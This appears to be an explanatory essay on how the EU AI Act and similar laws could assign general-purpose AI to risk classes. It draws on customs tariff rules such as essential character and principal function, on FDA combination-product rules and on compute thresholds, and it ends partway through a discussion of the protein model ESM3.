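# Classifying general-purpose AI by its dominant risk when the risk depends on use

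## Why a general-purpose model is hard to put in one risk class

Several governments now classify artificial intelligence by how much harm it might do, and the class determines what the companies involved must do about it. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind chat assistants are the most familiar examples. Such models are hard to classify by risk because the harm they do depends largely on how people use them, and people mostly choose those uses after someone has had to pick a class.

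### What a class decides

Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the rules for an AI system depend on its risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices at the top to minimal or no risk at the bottom. The strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment or credit scoring.

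According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, a company that sells a high-risk system must run a quality management system, keep documentation and logs, register the system where the Act calls for it, and put the system through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs, and keep the logs under the organisation's control for at least six months. An employer must tell its workers before it starts using such a system on them. The organisation must also tell people when a system for one of the listed uses helps to make decisions about them. None of these duties applies to a system outside the high-risk class, even if it runs on identical software.

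Much of this work comes due before anyone uses the product. The conformity assessment has to precede the sale. A company may also believe that its system escapes the class although the system belongs to one of the listed fields; under the European Commission's *Article 6* page, it must then write down its assessment before it markets the system. (The high-risk duties bind nobody yet. After an amendment in 2026, the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing has them start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.)

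Customs law similarly classifies goods first and then sets the duty. In *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies*, Grainger (2024) gives the example of coffee. Unroasted beans enter the EU duty-free, while roasted beans carry a 7.5 per cent duty unless a trade preference lowers it. The importer declares a code, which determines the rate regardless of what the buyer later does with the coffee.

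### Why one class is attractive, and what it assumes

Lawmakers like this arrangement because it is predictable. An importer who knows the code knows the duty, and one who is unsure can apply in advance for a binding ruling, which lasts three years in the EU. The AI Act's drafters wanted the same kind of predictability. They defined general-purpose models separately from AI systems to provide legal certainty, according to *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

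A single class also makes checking cheaper, although the initial classification can be expensive. It takes paid experts, and Grainger describes firms with hundreds of thousands of items to classify. But a firm classifies each product once and afterwards mainly watches for changes in the codes, and an official can check the goods against the declaration. If duties depended on each use, somebody would have to follow the product to every customer.

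Fairness between competitors also matters: two companies that sell the same product should face the same duties, whichever office handles their paperwork. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) accordingly list uniform application of the high-risk rules among their aims.

All of these advantages depend on the product having a feature that is relevant to the law's purpose and doesn't change between classification and use. Roasting is such a feature. A customs officer can see whether a bean has been roasted, and roasting can't be reversed.

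For AI systems in the listed fields, the Act bases the class mainly on the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This is a less reliable basis than roasting because it consists of what a seller has written about the product, but it works well enough for a narrow tool. Software built only to sort CVs will still be used for that after the sale, because it is not much good for anything else.

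*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, notes that a system designed for a use outside the high-risk class can move into it when someone repurposes it, and that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose AI can be harder to discern in the first place.

### One model, three companies

Anyone classifying "the AI" first has to say which object they mean and who is responsible for it. The working example from here on is a hypothetical assistant that its seller offers to businesses for any office task.

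A developer that trains a large language model ends up with a set of trained parameters and an architecture, the structure in which those parameters operate. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes this combination as the working definition of a model for today's neural networks. A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, above all an interface for inputs and outputs, and Recital 97 makes a similar distinction. The developer can still put the model on the market without those components, either as a download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to it. Under the Act, the developer is then the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The obligations for that role have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

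A second company pays for access to the model. It adds a chat window, a connection to customers' files and some standing instructions, and sells the result under its own name as the office assistant. This company is the provider of an AI system. Because the assistant keeps the model's ability to serve many purposes, it counts as a general-purpose AI system, as the European Commission's *Recital 100* page explains. (AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, normally count as systems as well, since they usually have some form of interface, the European Commission notes.)

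An employer then buys subscriptions for its staff. The employer is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and for its own work. An employee who plans a holiday with the assistant at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

These roles can change. If the developer sells its own assistant, it has the duties for both the model and the system. If the assistant has not been classed as high-risk and the employer changes its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's obligations, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The seller is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help with documentation and technical access unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a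 high-risk one.

The line between an AI model and an AI system is not clear-cut in practice. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that neither term has a clear, consistent definition. They collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models and related terms. Yet the EU now gives model providers and system providers different duties.

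Two cases show that harm can arise in either a model or the system built on it, so a risk class for one may miss harm in the other. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added to the system had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind its model. The service came back after its developer, OpenAI, added disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not reach it.

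### The office assistant at work

Most of the assistant's customers use it for drafting and coding. One customer uses it to rank job applicants. Occasionally, a user asks for help with a dangerous act, such as making a weapon.

The possible harms have little in common. A bad draft usually leads to an embarrassing letter or an afternoon of corrections. A biased ranking can keep applicants from getting a job, and they may never have used the product. Help with a weapon could lead to deaths, although such requests are rare and the assistant may refuse them. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is sensible, but the definition alone does not provide a way to add up such different harms across thousands of users. The dominant risk is the kind of harm that contributes most to a system's overall risk, and for the office assistant, it may depend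 on how that contribution is measured.

Even within a single field, different uses can fall into different risk classes. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives draft examples for recruitment. A tool that scores applicants and presents a "top 5" is high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. A tool that schedules interviews falls within the recruitment category but is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the category, because the candidate, not the employer, controls it.

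The office assistant can do all of these jobs without any change to its code. The jobs differ in what someone types, who types it and what happens to the answer, and the seller doesn't know any of this when it has to choose a class.

### What customs law has to offer

For decades, customs officials have had to classify products that could fit more than one category. They use the Harmonized System (HS), the international nomenclature that sorts traded goods into numbered headings, and countries base their customs duties on it. The World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?* reports that the system has more than 5,000 commodity groups and that more than 200 countries and economies use it. Its 21 broad sections are divided into chapters, four-digit headings and six-digit subheadings, and individual countries add their own digits. Green tea in packets of up to three kilograms,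 for instance, is 0902.10. Legally binding notes to the sections and chapters clarify what belongs where. Six general rules govern the choice of heading. Classifiers always start with Rule 1, which bases the choice on the wording of the headings and the notes.

In Grainger's example, a wooden table might belong with articles of wood in chapter 44 or with furniture in chapter 94, and a note to chapter 44 assigns wooden furniture to chapter 94. Rule 3 applies only when a product still fits two or more headings, and its tests include asking which material or component gives the goods their essential character. The method rests on the principle that every product has exactly one correct code, which the classifier must find from the product's objective properties.

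A dominant-attribute rule, such as the essential character test in tariff law, puts a product with several features into one class according to the feature that matters most. The analogy to AI is loose in places, because tariff headings mostly describe what goods are made of, how far they have been processed and what they are for, whereas a risk class should track how much harm a product may do. But in both fields, the law requires a single classification for a product with several features.

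Can a dominant-attribute rule work for general-purpose AI, when deployers largely set the risk? Customs practice and recent AI law between them suggest five ways to respond:

1. Classify the assistant by its principal function, as customs law does with a machine that performs several.
2. Give general-purpose models a class of their own that rests on capability, for which some laws take the amount of computation used in training as a sign.
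3. Leave the product as a whole unclassified and classify each use where it occurs, so that ranking applicants brings duties that drafting letters does not.
4. Presume that a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider has clearly and consistently excluded the high-risk uses.
5. Grade several factors together, as China proposes, and let the combined grade determine the class.

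## Classifying by principal function, as customs law does

The simplest way to give the office assistant a single class is to go by its main function. If it is mainly a drafting tool, it is classed as one, even though one customer uses it to rank job applicants. Customs officials classify machines with several functions this way. The European Parliament's briefing describes the AI Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A principal-function rule for general-purpose models would therefore be new to EU law, and the argument for it has to rest on an analogy with customs practice.

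The argument for borrowing from customs law has some force. Goods arriving at a port need a tariff code even if the tariff's drafters did not foresee them, so customs law had to develop a method that handles mixed goods and always gives one answer. In *SIA Kurcums Metal v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave legal certainty and ease of verification as reasons for judging goods by their objective characteristics. Both are as useful to a software seller as to an importer.

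The method also prevents a minor feature from determining how the whole product is classified. If one unusual use were enough to make the office assistant high-risk, its seller would have to complete a conformity assessment, keep logs and meet the other high-risk requirements for a product that nearly everyone uses to write letters. Customers who never use it to rank people would help pay for this.

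### Rule 3 in order

The EU's tariff schedule, the Combined Nomenclature, extends the Harmonized System's codes to eight digits and uses the same general rules. *Tariff classification of goods* (2025), a digest by the Court of Justice of the European Union of its own case law, reproduces Rule 3.

Under Rule 3(a), the classifier chooses the heading with the most specific description. An electric shaver goes under the heading for shavers, not a broader one for electrical household appliances. But when each heading describes only part of a mixed or composite product, the headings count as equally specific, even if one is worded more precisely, and the classifier must move on to Rule 3(b).

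The United States uses the same rule, and the United States Court of International Trade's *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2002) shows how the order is applied. Toy Biz had imported plastic X-Men figures with a small slide projector built into the chest. The duty was 12 per cent on dolls and 6.8 per cent on other toys. The government argued that the figures were simply dolls with a mechanism, since official notes to the tariff allow for dolls that move their limbs or produce a voice. The judge disagreed, writing that "human beings do not project film images from their chests". The figures were composite goods, so Rule 3(b) governed them, but the judge had too little evidence to decide whether the figure or the projector mattered more and left that question open.

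Under Rule 3(b), the classifier treats the whole product as if it consisted of the material or component that gives it its essential character. The rule contains no method for finding that component, so the courts have had to supply one.

The best-known method is to imagine the product without one of its components. In *Sportex GmbH & Co. v Oberfinanzdirektion Hamburg* (1988), the Court of Justice of the European Communities, as the same EU court was then called, considered sheets for making tubes that were, by weight, 42 per cent carbon fibre, 36 per cent epoxy resin and 22 per cent glass-fibre mesh. The company wanted them classified under a heading for articles of stone and other mineral substances, while the German revenue office wanted them under plastics. Everyone agreed that the material would lose its characteristic flexibility without the resin. The Court therefore held that the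 resin gave the sheets their essential character and that they were plastics, although the carbon fibre weighed more.

The removal test doesn't always single out one component. Kurcums Metal imported cables of polypropylene and steel wire from Russia into Latvia for use in deep-sea fishing nets. The Latvian tax authority said the steel gave the cables their strength, and the company said the polypropylene did. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated the removal test and added, from the official notes to the Harmonized System, that the essential character may come from the nature of a material or component, its bulk, quantity, weight or value, or its role in the use of the goods, depending on the goods. On the documents it had, the Court saw no sign that the cables would still be suitable for deep-sea nets if either material were missing. Neither material alone therefore gave the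 cables their essential character, though the Court left the final check to the Latvian judges.

The factors on the list have no set weights. In *Siebrand* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union classified fermented drinks with added distilled alcohol with spirits, based on their distilled alcohol content, their taste, smell and appearance, and their intended use as spirits. In *Toorank Productions* (2016), it explained that a larger share of one kind of alcohol is only one criterion among several. An official who applies Rule 3(b) therefore uses judgment, even though the result is a single code.

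Rule 3(c) applies when that judgment fails. The classifier picks whichever heading comes last in numerical order among those that deserve equal consideration. Steel cables, in heading 7312, come after plastic ropes, in heading 5607, so Kurcums Metal's cables would count as steel. This exposed the company to anti-dumping duties, which are extra charges on imports that foreign producers sell at unfairly low prices. The Court added that this consequence must not affect the choice of heading. An importer and an official who both reach Rule 3(c) with the same headings will get the same answer, even though the numbering is not a measure of what a cable really is.

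### Machines that do several things

Section XVI of the Harmonized System covers machinery and electrical equipment. Its Note 3 applies to separate machines fitted together into a whole, and to single machines that can perform several complementary or alternative functions. In both cases, the classifier treats the product as the machine that performs the principal function. Like other section notes, Note 3 applies before Rule 3. The office assistant has no separable parts for drafting and ranking, so its closest match in the tariff is a single machine with alternative functions.

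British Sky Broadcasting's Sky+ box received satellite television and could also record it on a hard disk. It was duty-free as a receiver but would have carried a duty of 13.9 per cent as a recorder, according to Agence Europe's *decoders with a hard disk drive must be classified as set top*. Under the European Commission's explanatory notes, any such box with a hard disk counted as a recorder. In its 2011 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union disregarded those notes because they contradicted the tariff. It held that both subheadings covered goods that can receive and record, and that the choice between them depended on the product's main function. To identify that function, classifiers should consider in particular what consumers would regard as principal and what as ancillary. Someone who subscribes to a television service mainly wants to watch television, so the box was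 classified as a receiver.

Amazon's e-readers raised a harder problem, because the tariff had no subheading for their principal function. The devices displayed books, could read them aloud and included a dictionary. Amazon asked for the subheading covering electrical machines with translation or dictionary functions, and a court in Hamburg agreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Amazon EU* (2015) that a product's ancillary function cannot determine its class, even if the tariff has a subheading for that function and none for the principal one. The devices therefore belonged in the residual subheading for other electrical apparatus if the German judges confirmed that reading was their principal function.

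When no function is the main one, the World Customs Organization's explanatory notes to Section XVI require the use of Rule 3(c), unless the context requires something else. Under that rule, the classifier chooses whichever of the equally suitable headings comes last in numerical order.

Before concluding that a machine's principal function cannot be determined, an official can also compare how well it performs each function. *Kamino International Logistics* (2009) concerned whether flat-screen monitors that could show pictures from a computer, a games console or a video player were of a kind principally used with computers. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the authorities could not decide this from the number and type of sockets alone. They also had to assess how far the monitors could perform each function, and how well.

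### What a product is mainly for

Some tariff headings describe goods by their use. The classifier then looks for a product's main intended use, judged from its objective characteristics. The product can have other uses too.

In *Kawasaki Motors Europe* (2016), the importer wanted all-terrain vehicles classified under the subheadings for agricultural and forestry tractors. The customs authorities refused, and a Commission regulation supported them because the vehicles lacked certain farm equipment, such as a hydraulic lift or a winch. But the vehicles had a towing hitch and could push at least twice their own weight. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a vehicle's design and equipment can make it suitable for farm or forestry work without matching a fixed list of devices. It was irrelevant that people might also ride the vehicles for fun. The classification depended on characteristics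 that could be established when the goods cleared customs.

In *TDK-Lambda Germany* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that power converters do not qualify for a tariff subheading just because they are compatible with the use it names. That use must be their main one. The company had imported converters 75 times and declared them under a duty-free subheading for converters of a kind used with telecommunications equipment and computers. After an inspection, customs officials put them in a subheading with a 3.3 per cent duty instead, because the converters would work with other things as well as computers.

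The United States has a similar rule for headings that depend on use. Additional US Rule of Interpretation 1(a) classifies an import by the principal use, at or just before the date of import, of the class or kind of goods to which it belongs. How a particular importer's customers use the goods is not decisive. American courts have understood the principal use as the one that exceeds any other single use, so it may account for less than half of all use. Separate actual-use rules follow the individual goods and require proof.

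To decide which class or kind a product belongs to, the same courts use factors from *United States v. Carborundum Co.* (1976). They look at the product's physical characteristics, what its buyers expect from it, the channels through which it is sold, and the setting of the sale, including advertising and accessories. They also consider whether buyers use it in the same way as other goods of the class, whether that use makes economic sense, and whether the trade recognises it. All of these factors except the physical characteristics concern the market around the product, which makes the American test easier to apply to software than a comparison of weights and materials.

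### When no component stands out

Latvijas propāna gāze, a Latvian company, imported liquefied petroleum gas from Russia in 2009 and early 2010. The quality certificate gave the contents by group: 58.32 per cent propane and propylene, up to 39.99 per cent butane and butylene, and 0.32 per cent methane, ethane and ethylene. The company declared the mixture under a subheading for other petroleum gases. The tax authority thought propane predominated and reclassified the mixture as propane.

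A scientific opinion in the case concluded that no single substance could be identified as giving the mixture its essential character. The tax authority fell back on the presumption that the largest component did. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this presumption in 2016. The certificate also did not establish which component was the largest, because it listed propane and propylene together, and there might have been more propylene than propane. Rule 3(c) therefore applied, which placed the mixture under the last subheading, the one for other gases.

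The case ended in Latvia with a win for the company, and the judges revoked the demand for payment (Kataja, 2016, *The Supreme Court upholds the judgment of the regional court*). The code the company had declared carried a duty of 0 per cent.

Size can still count. Quantity and weight are both on the Court's list of factors, and the ruling concerned a mixture in which the components together gave the character and their exact amounts were unknown. But an official cannot assume that the component with the biggest share gives the essential character. When no dominant component can be found, the fallback rule is unrelated to what is at stake. It led to a heading exposed to anti-dumping duties for the cables and to no duty for the gas.

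### Can a rule for raising revenue manage danger?

The obvious objection is that customs duties exist to raise revenue and protect producers. If an official puts a cable under the wrong heading, somebody pays too much or too little, and a refund or back payment can correct it. But a safety regulator who looks only at a product's main function may overlook the function that hurts someone.

In EU case law, a product's classification under one law can inform its classification under another but doesn't determine it. In *LEK* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a medicinal product under EU health law need not go under the tariff heading for medicaments, because the health rules exist to protect the public and the tariff has different objectives. In *Pfizer Consumer Healthcare* (2020), however, the Court treated the status of self-heating pain patches as medical devices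 as further evidence that they had a medical purpose.

So a principal-function rule's success at the border doesn't prove that it would work for AI. But safety law also has dominant-attribute rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate centres for drugs, medical devices and biological products, and many treatments combine them. US law assigns each combination to a centre by its primary mode of action, the one that contributes most to the intended therapeutic effect. A drug-coated stent works mainly by holding an artery open, while the drug helps to stop the artery from narrowing again, so the device centre leads. An implanted disc that slowly releases chemotherapy at a tumour site works mainly as a drug, so the drug centre leads.

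The FDA's fallback is also better suited to classifying by danger than the tariff's, because it doesn't depend on heading numbers. If officials cannot identify the primary mode of action with reasonable certainty, they send the product to the centre that handles combinations raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If none does, they choose the centre with the most expertise in the most significant of those questions.

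The FDA's rule shows that regulators can classify products by a dominant attribute where lives are at stake. The rule decides which centre leads the review, but the reviewers of a coated stent still examine the drug, and the manufacturer still has to meet manufacturing requirements for both parts. By contrast, a customs classifier who decides that an e-reader is for reading can ignore its dictionary function. The FDA precedent therefore supports using a principal function to choose the lead authority for an AI product, but gives little support to dropping the duties attached to its other functions.

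### Main purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act already contains small pieces of a dominant-purpose test. Its high-risk class for credit scoring has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission reads this exception narrowly, requiring fraud detection to be the system's main intended purpose. The exception does not cover checks for money laundering or terrorist financing. Systems for those checks often fall outside the credit class anyway, because they don't typically assess creditworthiness. The guidelines are a draft from May 2026 and would not bind the courts.

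A bank could not use this exception for a system that mainly scores borrowers and also catches some fraud. Here, the main-purpose test can only remove a system from a high-risk class, and it does so only if the system's harmless purpose is its main one.

The Act's definition of biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their bodily data, similarly excludes a system that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The recitals give the example of social network filters that alter faces in photos or videos. This exception is also narrow, and it applies to one listed use rather than the whole product.

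For the other listed uses, the Act doesn't require the risky purpose to be the main one. It is normally enough that one of a system's intended purposes is on the list. Some tariff provisions also don't depend on the principal function. In *Digitalnet* (2012), the disputed subheading covered set-top boxes that could both receive television and reach the internet through a built-in modem. The Court of Justice of the European Union saw no need to decide which function was principal, since the wording required both. Someone applying customs method to the AI Act would start with the Act's wording, as Rule 1 requires, and might never get to the principal function. To make a principal-function rule govern general-purpose systems, legislators would have to rewrite the high-risk list so that a listed purpose counted only when it was the main one.

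### The office assistant under each test

Legislators could classify AI products by principal function, using a schedule written like a tariff. One heading would cover drafting tools, another recruitment tools, and a residual heading all other software. Only recruitment tools would be classed as high-risk.

Rule 3(a) does not decide between "recruitment tool" and "drafting tool". Each describes only part of what the assistant does, so by analogy with composite goods they count as equally specific, even though "recruitment tool" may look more precise.

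Under the removal test, the language model gives the assistant its essential character, because without it the assistant could neither draft nor rank. But this is true of every product built on a language model, so it doesn't distinguish a drafting tool from a recruitment tool. The test works better on functions than on components. Most buyers would still consider the product an office assistant if it didn't rank applicants, but not if it didn't draft. This suggests that drafting is the principal function, but applying the test to functions departs from *Sportex*, where the resin was a physical ingredient.

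The factors in the longer list in *Kurcums Metal* support different classifications. Bulk and weight do not apply here. Quantity favours drafting, because most customers use the assistant for drafting and coding. Value could favour recruitment if a large employer would pay more for a shortlist of candidates than for all its letters. Because the list does not set how much each factor counts, two careful officials could disagree.

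Note 3 does much better. If a regulator asks buyers of a general office product what they bought it for, as in the Sky+ case, most will presumably mention writing and similar work. The assistant is then classified as a drafting tool and avoids the high-risk class. If its principal function is broader, such as helping with any office task, it falls under the residual heading, following *Amazon EU*, and still avoids the high-risk class. For the e-reader, "other" was just another line in the tariff. In this schedule, as in the AI Act, a system that fits none of the listed uses escapes the high-risk duties, so a product that raises concern because of its range of uses is treated leniently.

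Another weakness of relying on the buyers' view is that it can leave out the people the product harms. Whoever bought a Sky+ box also watched it. But when an employer buys the assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, a bad ranking harms the applicants, and nobody would ask them which function is principal.

The main-use cases also keep the assistant out of the recruitment class. Under *TDK-Lambda*, the ability to rank applicants shows only that the assistant is compatible with recruitment. Under *Kawasaki*, an official would look for design features that suit the product to a particular use, and a chat window suits every use. A ready-made template for scoring CVs or a built-in connection to a recruitment database would be closer to the towing hitch. Even then, the class would change only if recruitment became the main use.

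The American principal-use rule would probably also classify assistants of this kind as drafting tools, even if drafting makes up only a third of their use, as long as no other single use is more common. Advertising and sales channels would support that classification for a product sold for any office task. The official would need figures on use across the whole class of products, and whether those figures help assess harm is a separate question.

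If an official finds that no function dominates, Rule 3(c) chooses the last-numbered of the competing headings. This always produces an answer, but the answer depends on how the headings were numbered. Legislators could improve on this by numbering the AI classes from mildest to strictest, so that a tie would put the assistant in the high-risk class. The rule would be as certain as the customs rule, and its order would have a reason, which the tariff's numbering lacks. However, it would subject the most versatile products to heavy obligations.

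An approach modelled on the FDA's would treat drafting as the assistant's main contribution and make the authority that supervises ordinary business software the lead regulator. The recruitment rules would still apply to the ranking function. This is the most defensible result, but a single class would no longer determine the product's duties.

None of these tests covers requests for help with a weapon. No seller advertises the assistant for that purpose, hardly any buyer would name it as a function, and it will never be the main use. A regulator worried about such requests has to consider what the underlying model can do rather than what the product is for.

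## Giving general-purpose models a class of their own, based on capability

A large language model has no principal function for an official to identify. The model behind the office assistant can draft a letter, rank applicants or explain a chemical reaction, and it keeps all these abilities even if a customer uses it only for letters. The EU and South Korea have therefore made the breadth or power of AI a separate ground for classification, which depends on what the developer built regardless of how anyone later uses it.

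Part of the argument for a capability class is practical. A developer can test one model for dangerous abilities before release, so that thousands of employers don't each have to test their own assistant for abilities they never meant to use. A capability class also covers the weapon requests that a principal-function rule misses, because a developer can check how well the model would answer them.

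### The tariff heading for computers

Computers gave customs officials a similar problem. The notes to chapter 84 of the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System apply the principal-purpose test to most machines with several purposes. But computers have their own heading, 8471, for "automatic data-processing machines".

To qualify, a machine must be able to store its programs and the data they immediately need, and users must be able to program it freely to suit their requirements. It must also be able to perform the calculations they specify and to run, without human intervention, programs that change their execution by logical decision. The buyer's intended use doesn't affect the classification, so a computer that a bakery buys for its payroll goes under the same heading as one that a university buys to model the weather.

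The heading for computers excludes any machine that contains a computer or works with one but performs a specific function other than data processing. Such a machine goes under the heading for its function, or under a residual heading if there is none. Without this exclusion, anything with a computer inside could count as a computer.

European courts spent years working out what a specific function is. In *Peacock AG mod Hauptzollamt Paderborn* (2000), a case about network cards, the European Court of Justice held that devices designed solely for computers, which connect directly to them and pass data in and out, have no specific function because they could do nothing without a computer. In *Hewlett Packard France and Hewlett Packard Europe BV v Commission* (2001), the Court of First Instance applied this to switches, hubs and a device that links printers to an office network. The European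 Commission had argued that such products belong with telecommunications equipment because they transmit data. The judges answered that every unit of a computer system transmits data, so the Commission's reading would have left the rule for computer units with no purpose.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *Olicom* (2007). Olicom's cards connected laptops to an office network and also worked as modems. The Danish authorities had classified them as telecommunications equipment because of the modem. The Court held that converting signals into and out of a form a computer can use is itself data processing.

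The machines in the European Court of Justice's *Kip Europe & Ors* (2008) could print, scan and copy. French customs wanted to charge 6 per cent duty on them as photocopiers, while computer printers were duty-free. Three governments and the Commission argued that the machines could copy without a computer and therefore had a specific function, which excluded them from the computer category. The Court disagreed, explaining that the exclusion is for machines whose function has nothing to do with data processing and which merely contain a computer or work with one. It did not apply to these machines because they also printed and scanned for computers.

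However, a printer or scanner counted as part of a computer system only if it was of a kind used solely or principally in one. The Court therefore told the French judges to determine whether copying was secondary to the machine's other functions or just as important. They were to consider the printing and copying speeds, the number of paper trays and whether the machine fed originals automatically. If copying was equally important, they were to classify the machine under Rule 3. The principal-function test was therefore still used to decide whether borderline machines belonged in the class, although the class does not otherwise depend on it.

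The current notes settle many of these disputes by listing exclusions. Heading 8471 no longer covers printers, copiers, network equipment or monitors when they arrive separately from a computer.

A computer can also be excluded from the class. In *Ikegami Electronics (Europe) GmbH v Oberfinanzdirektion Nürnberg* (2005), the European Court of Justice considered a machine with a processor, a keyboard, a modem and Windows, as well as connections for up to eight cameras. It recorded the cameras' signals, compressed them and showed them on a screen. The Court held that this was a specific function other than data processing. It later said in *Kip Europe* that the machine as equipped could be used only for video surveillance because it lacked the software for anything else.

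Sony's PlayStation 2 shows that even a freely programmable machine can be classified as something other than a computer. The High Court of Justice's *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd. v Customs and Excise* (2005) recounts how an EU committee accepted that users could program the console freely but still chose the heading for video games. Video games carried a 1.7 per cent duty until the end of 2003, while computers carried none, and Sony wanted about 50 million euros back. The Court of First Instance annulled the resulting EU regulation because of a defect in its reasoning, but recognised that the console was mainly for playing games and could be classified under that heading. The World Customs Organization chose the same heading in 2004.

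In these disputes, importers wanted their products classed as general-purpose because that class was duty-free. AI developers have the opposite incentive, since a general-purpose class brings them obligations, and some may prefer to present a broad model as a narrow one. *Ikegami* suggests judging such a claim by what the product can do as supplied, which works for a recorder with no other software. The test works less well for a language model, because a seller can instruct an assistant to discuss only letters while the model keeps its wider abilities, and a user may find a way round the instruction.

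The *Kip Europe* machines were closer to this situation. Kip shipped each one with the hardware and software for every function, and customers bought a code to unlock the functions they wanted. The Court still analysed the machines as printers, scanners and copiers, whichever functions a customer had paid for.

### How the EU class works

Like the computer heading, the AI Act starts with what a product can do. A general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", handle many tasks and fit into many products, regardless of how the developer puts it on the market.

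The Act doesn't define significant generality. Its recitals suggest that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, that is, without people labelling the examples. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a more practical criterion. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explains that this criterion has two parts. The developer must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, and the model must be able to generate language, as text or audio, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

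The criterion is only indicative. A model that meets it may still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The guidelines, which don't bind the courts, call for a case-by-case assessment.

Every provider of a model in this class must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act treats as a risk specific to the most capable models.

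The Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluations and benchmarks can establish that a model has these capabilities. The Act also presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's guidelines. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. An annex lists the criteria for that decision, including the kinds of input and output the model handles.

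A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the class. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

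These duties are already in force, unlike those for high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### Korea's higher threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses training compute to define a class, but its threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's presumption threshold. The class covers AI systems rather than models and is separate from the class for high-impact AI, which depends on the field of use. The implementing decree adds criteria for how advanced the technology is and how much risk it poses, so a system doesn't qualify on compute alone. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life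 and have arrangements for handling safety incidents.

Outsiders can't easily tell which systems qualify, because developers seldom publish their training compute and the further conditions call for judgment.

In the EU, a general-purpose model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to belong in the class, but its developer can contest this, and the Commission can add general-purpose models below the threshold. In Korea, 10^26 is a minimum, so a system trained with less compute stays outside the class, however strong the other evidence that it is dangerous.

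### Which dangers travel with a model

A class based on capability makes sense only if some dangers stay with a model however people use it. In the Chinese case, a check on the model alone could have missed AlienChat's problem, which came from added components. In the Italian case, by contrast, the personal data used to train ChatGPT may have stayed in the model.

The more serious example is abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. ESM3 is a family of models that work with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so researchers can design new proteins for uses such as medicine. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. The two larger versions are accessed through their developer's API, which has safety filters that the downloaded version lacks. Qureshi and colleagues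 report that all three have the same core functionality, although they expect the larger ones to do better on harder tasks.

The team then considered the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that access to ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based this on their own reading of the model's documentation and did not test it by experiment. They acknowledged that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory, and that other researchers doubt whether today's biological tools add much to real-world risk.

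This shows that an ability can be copied along with the file, but not how often harm would follow, which still depends on the user's skill, equipment and intentions. A capability class therefore suits harms severe enough to justify precautions even when few users would attempt them. It is less useful against a biased ranking, where the danger comes from an employer using an ordinary ability badly.

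### A biological model that may escape the class

ESM3 raises the kind of concern that the systemic-risk rules address, but it may fall outside them. The Act applies those rules only to general-purpose models, so if ESM3 is too narrow to count as one, the Commission never considers whether it is dangerous.

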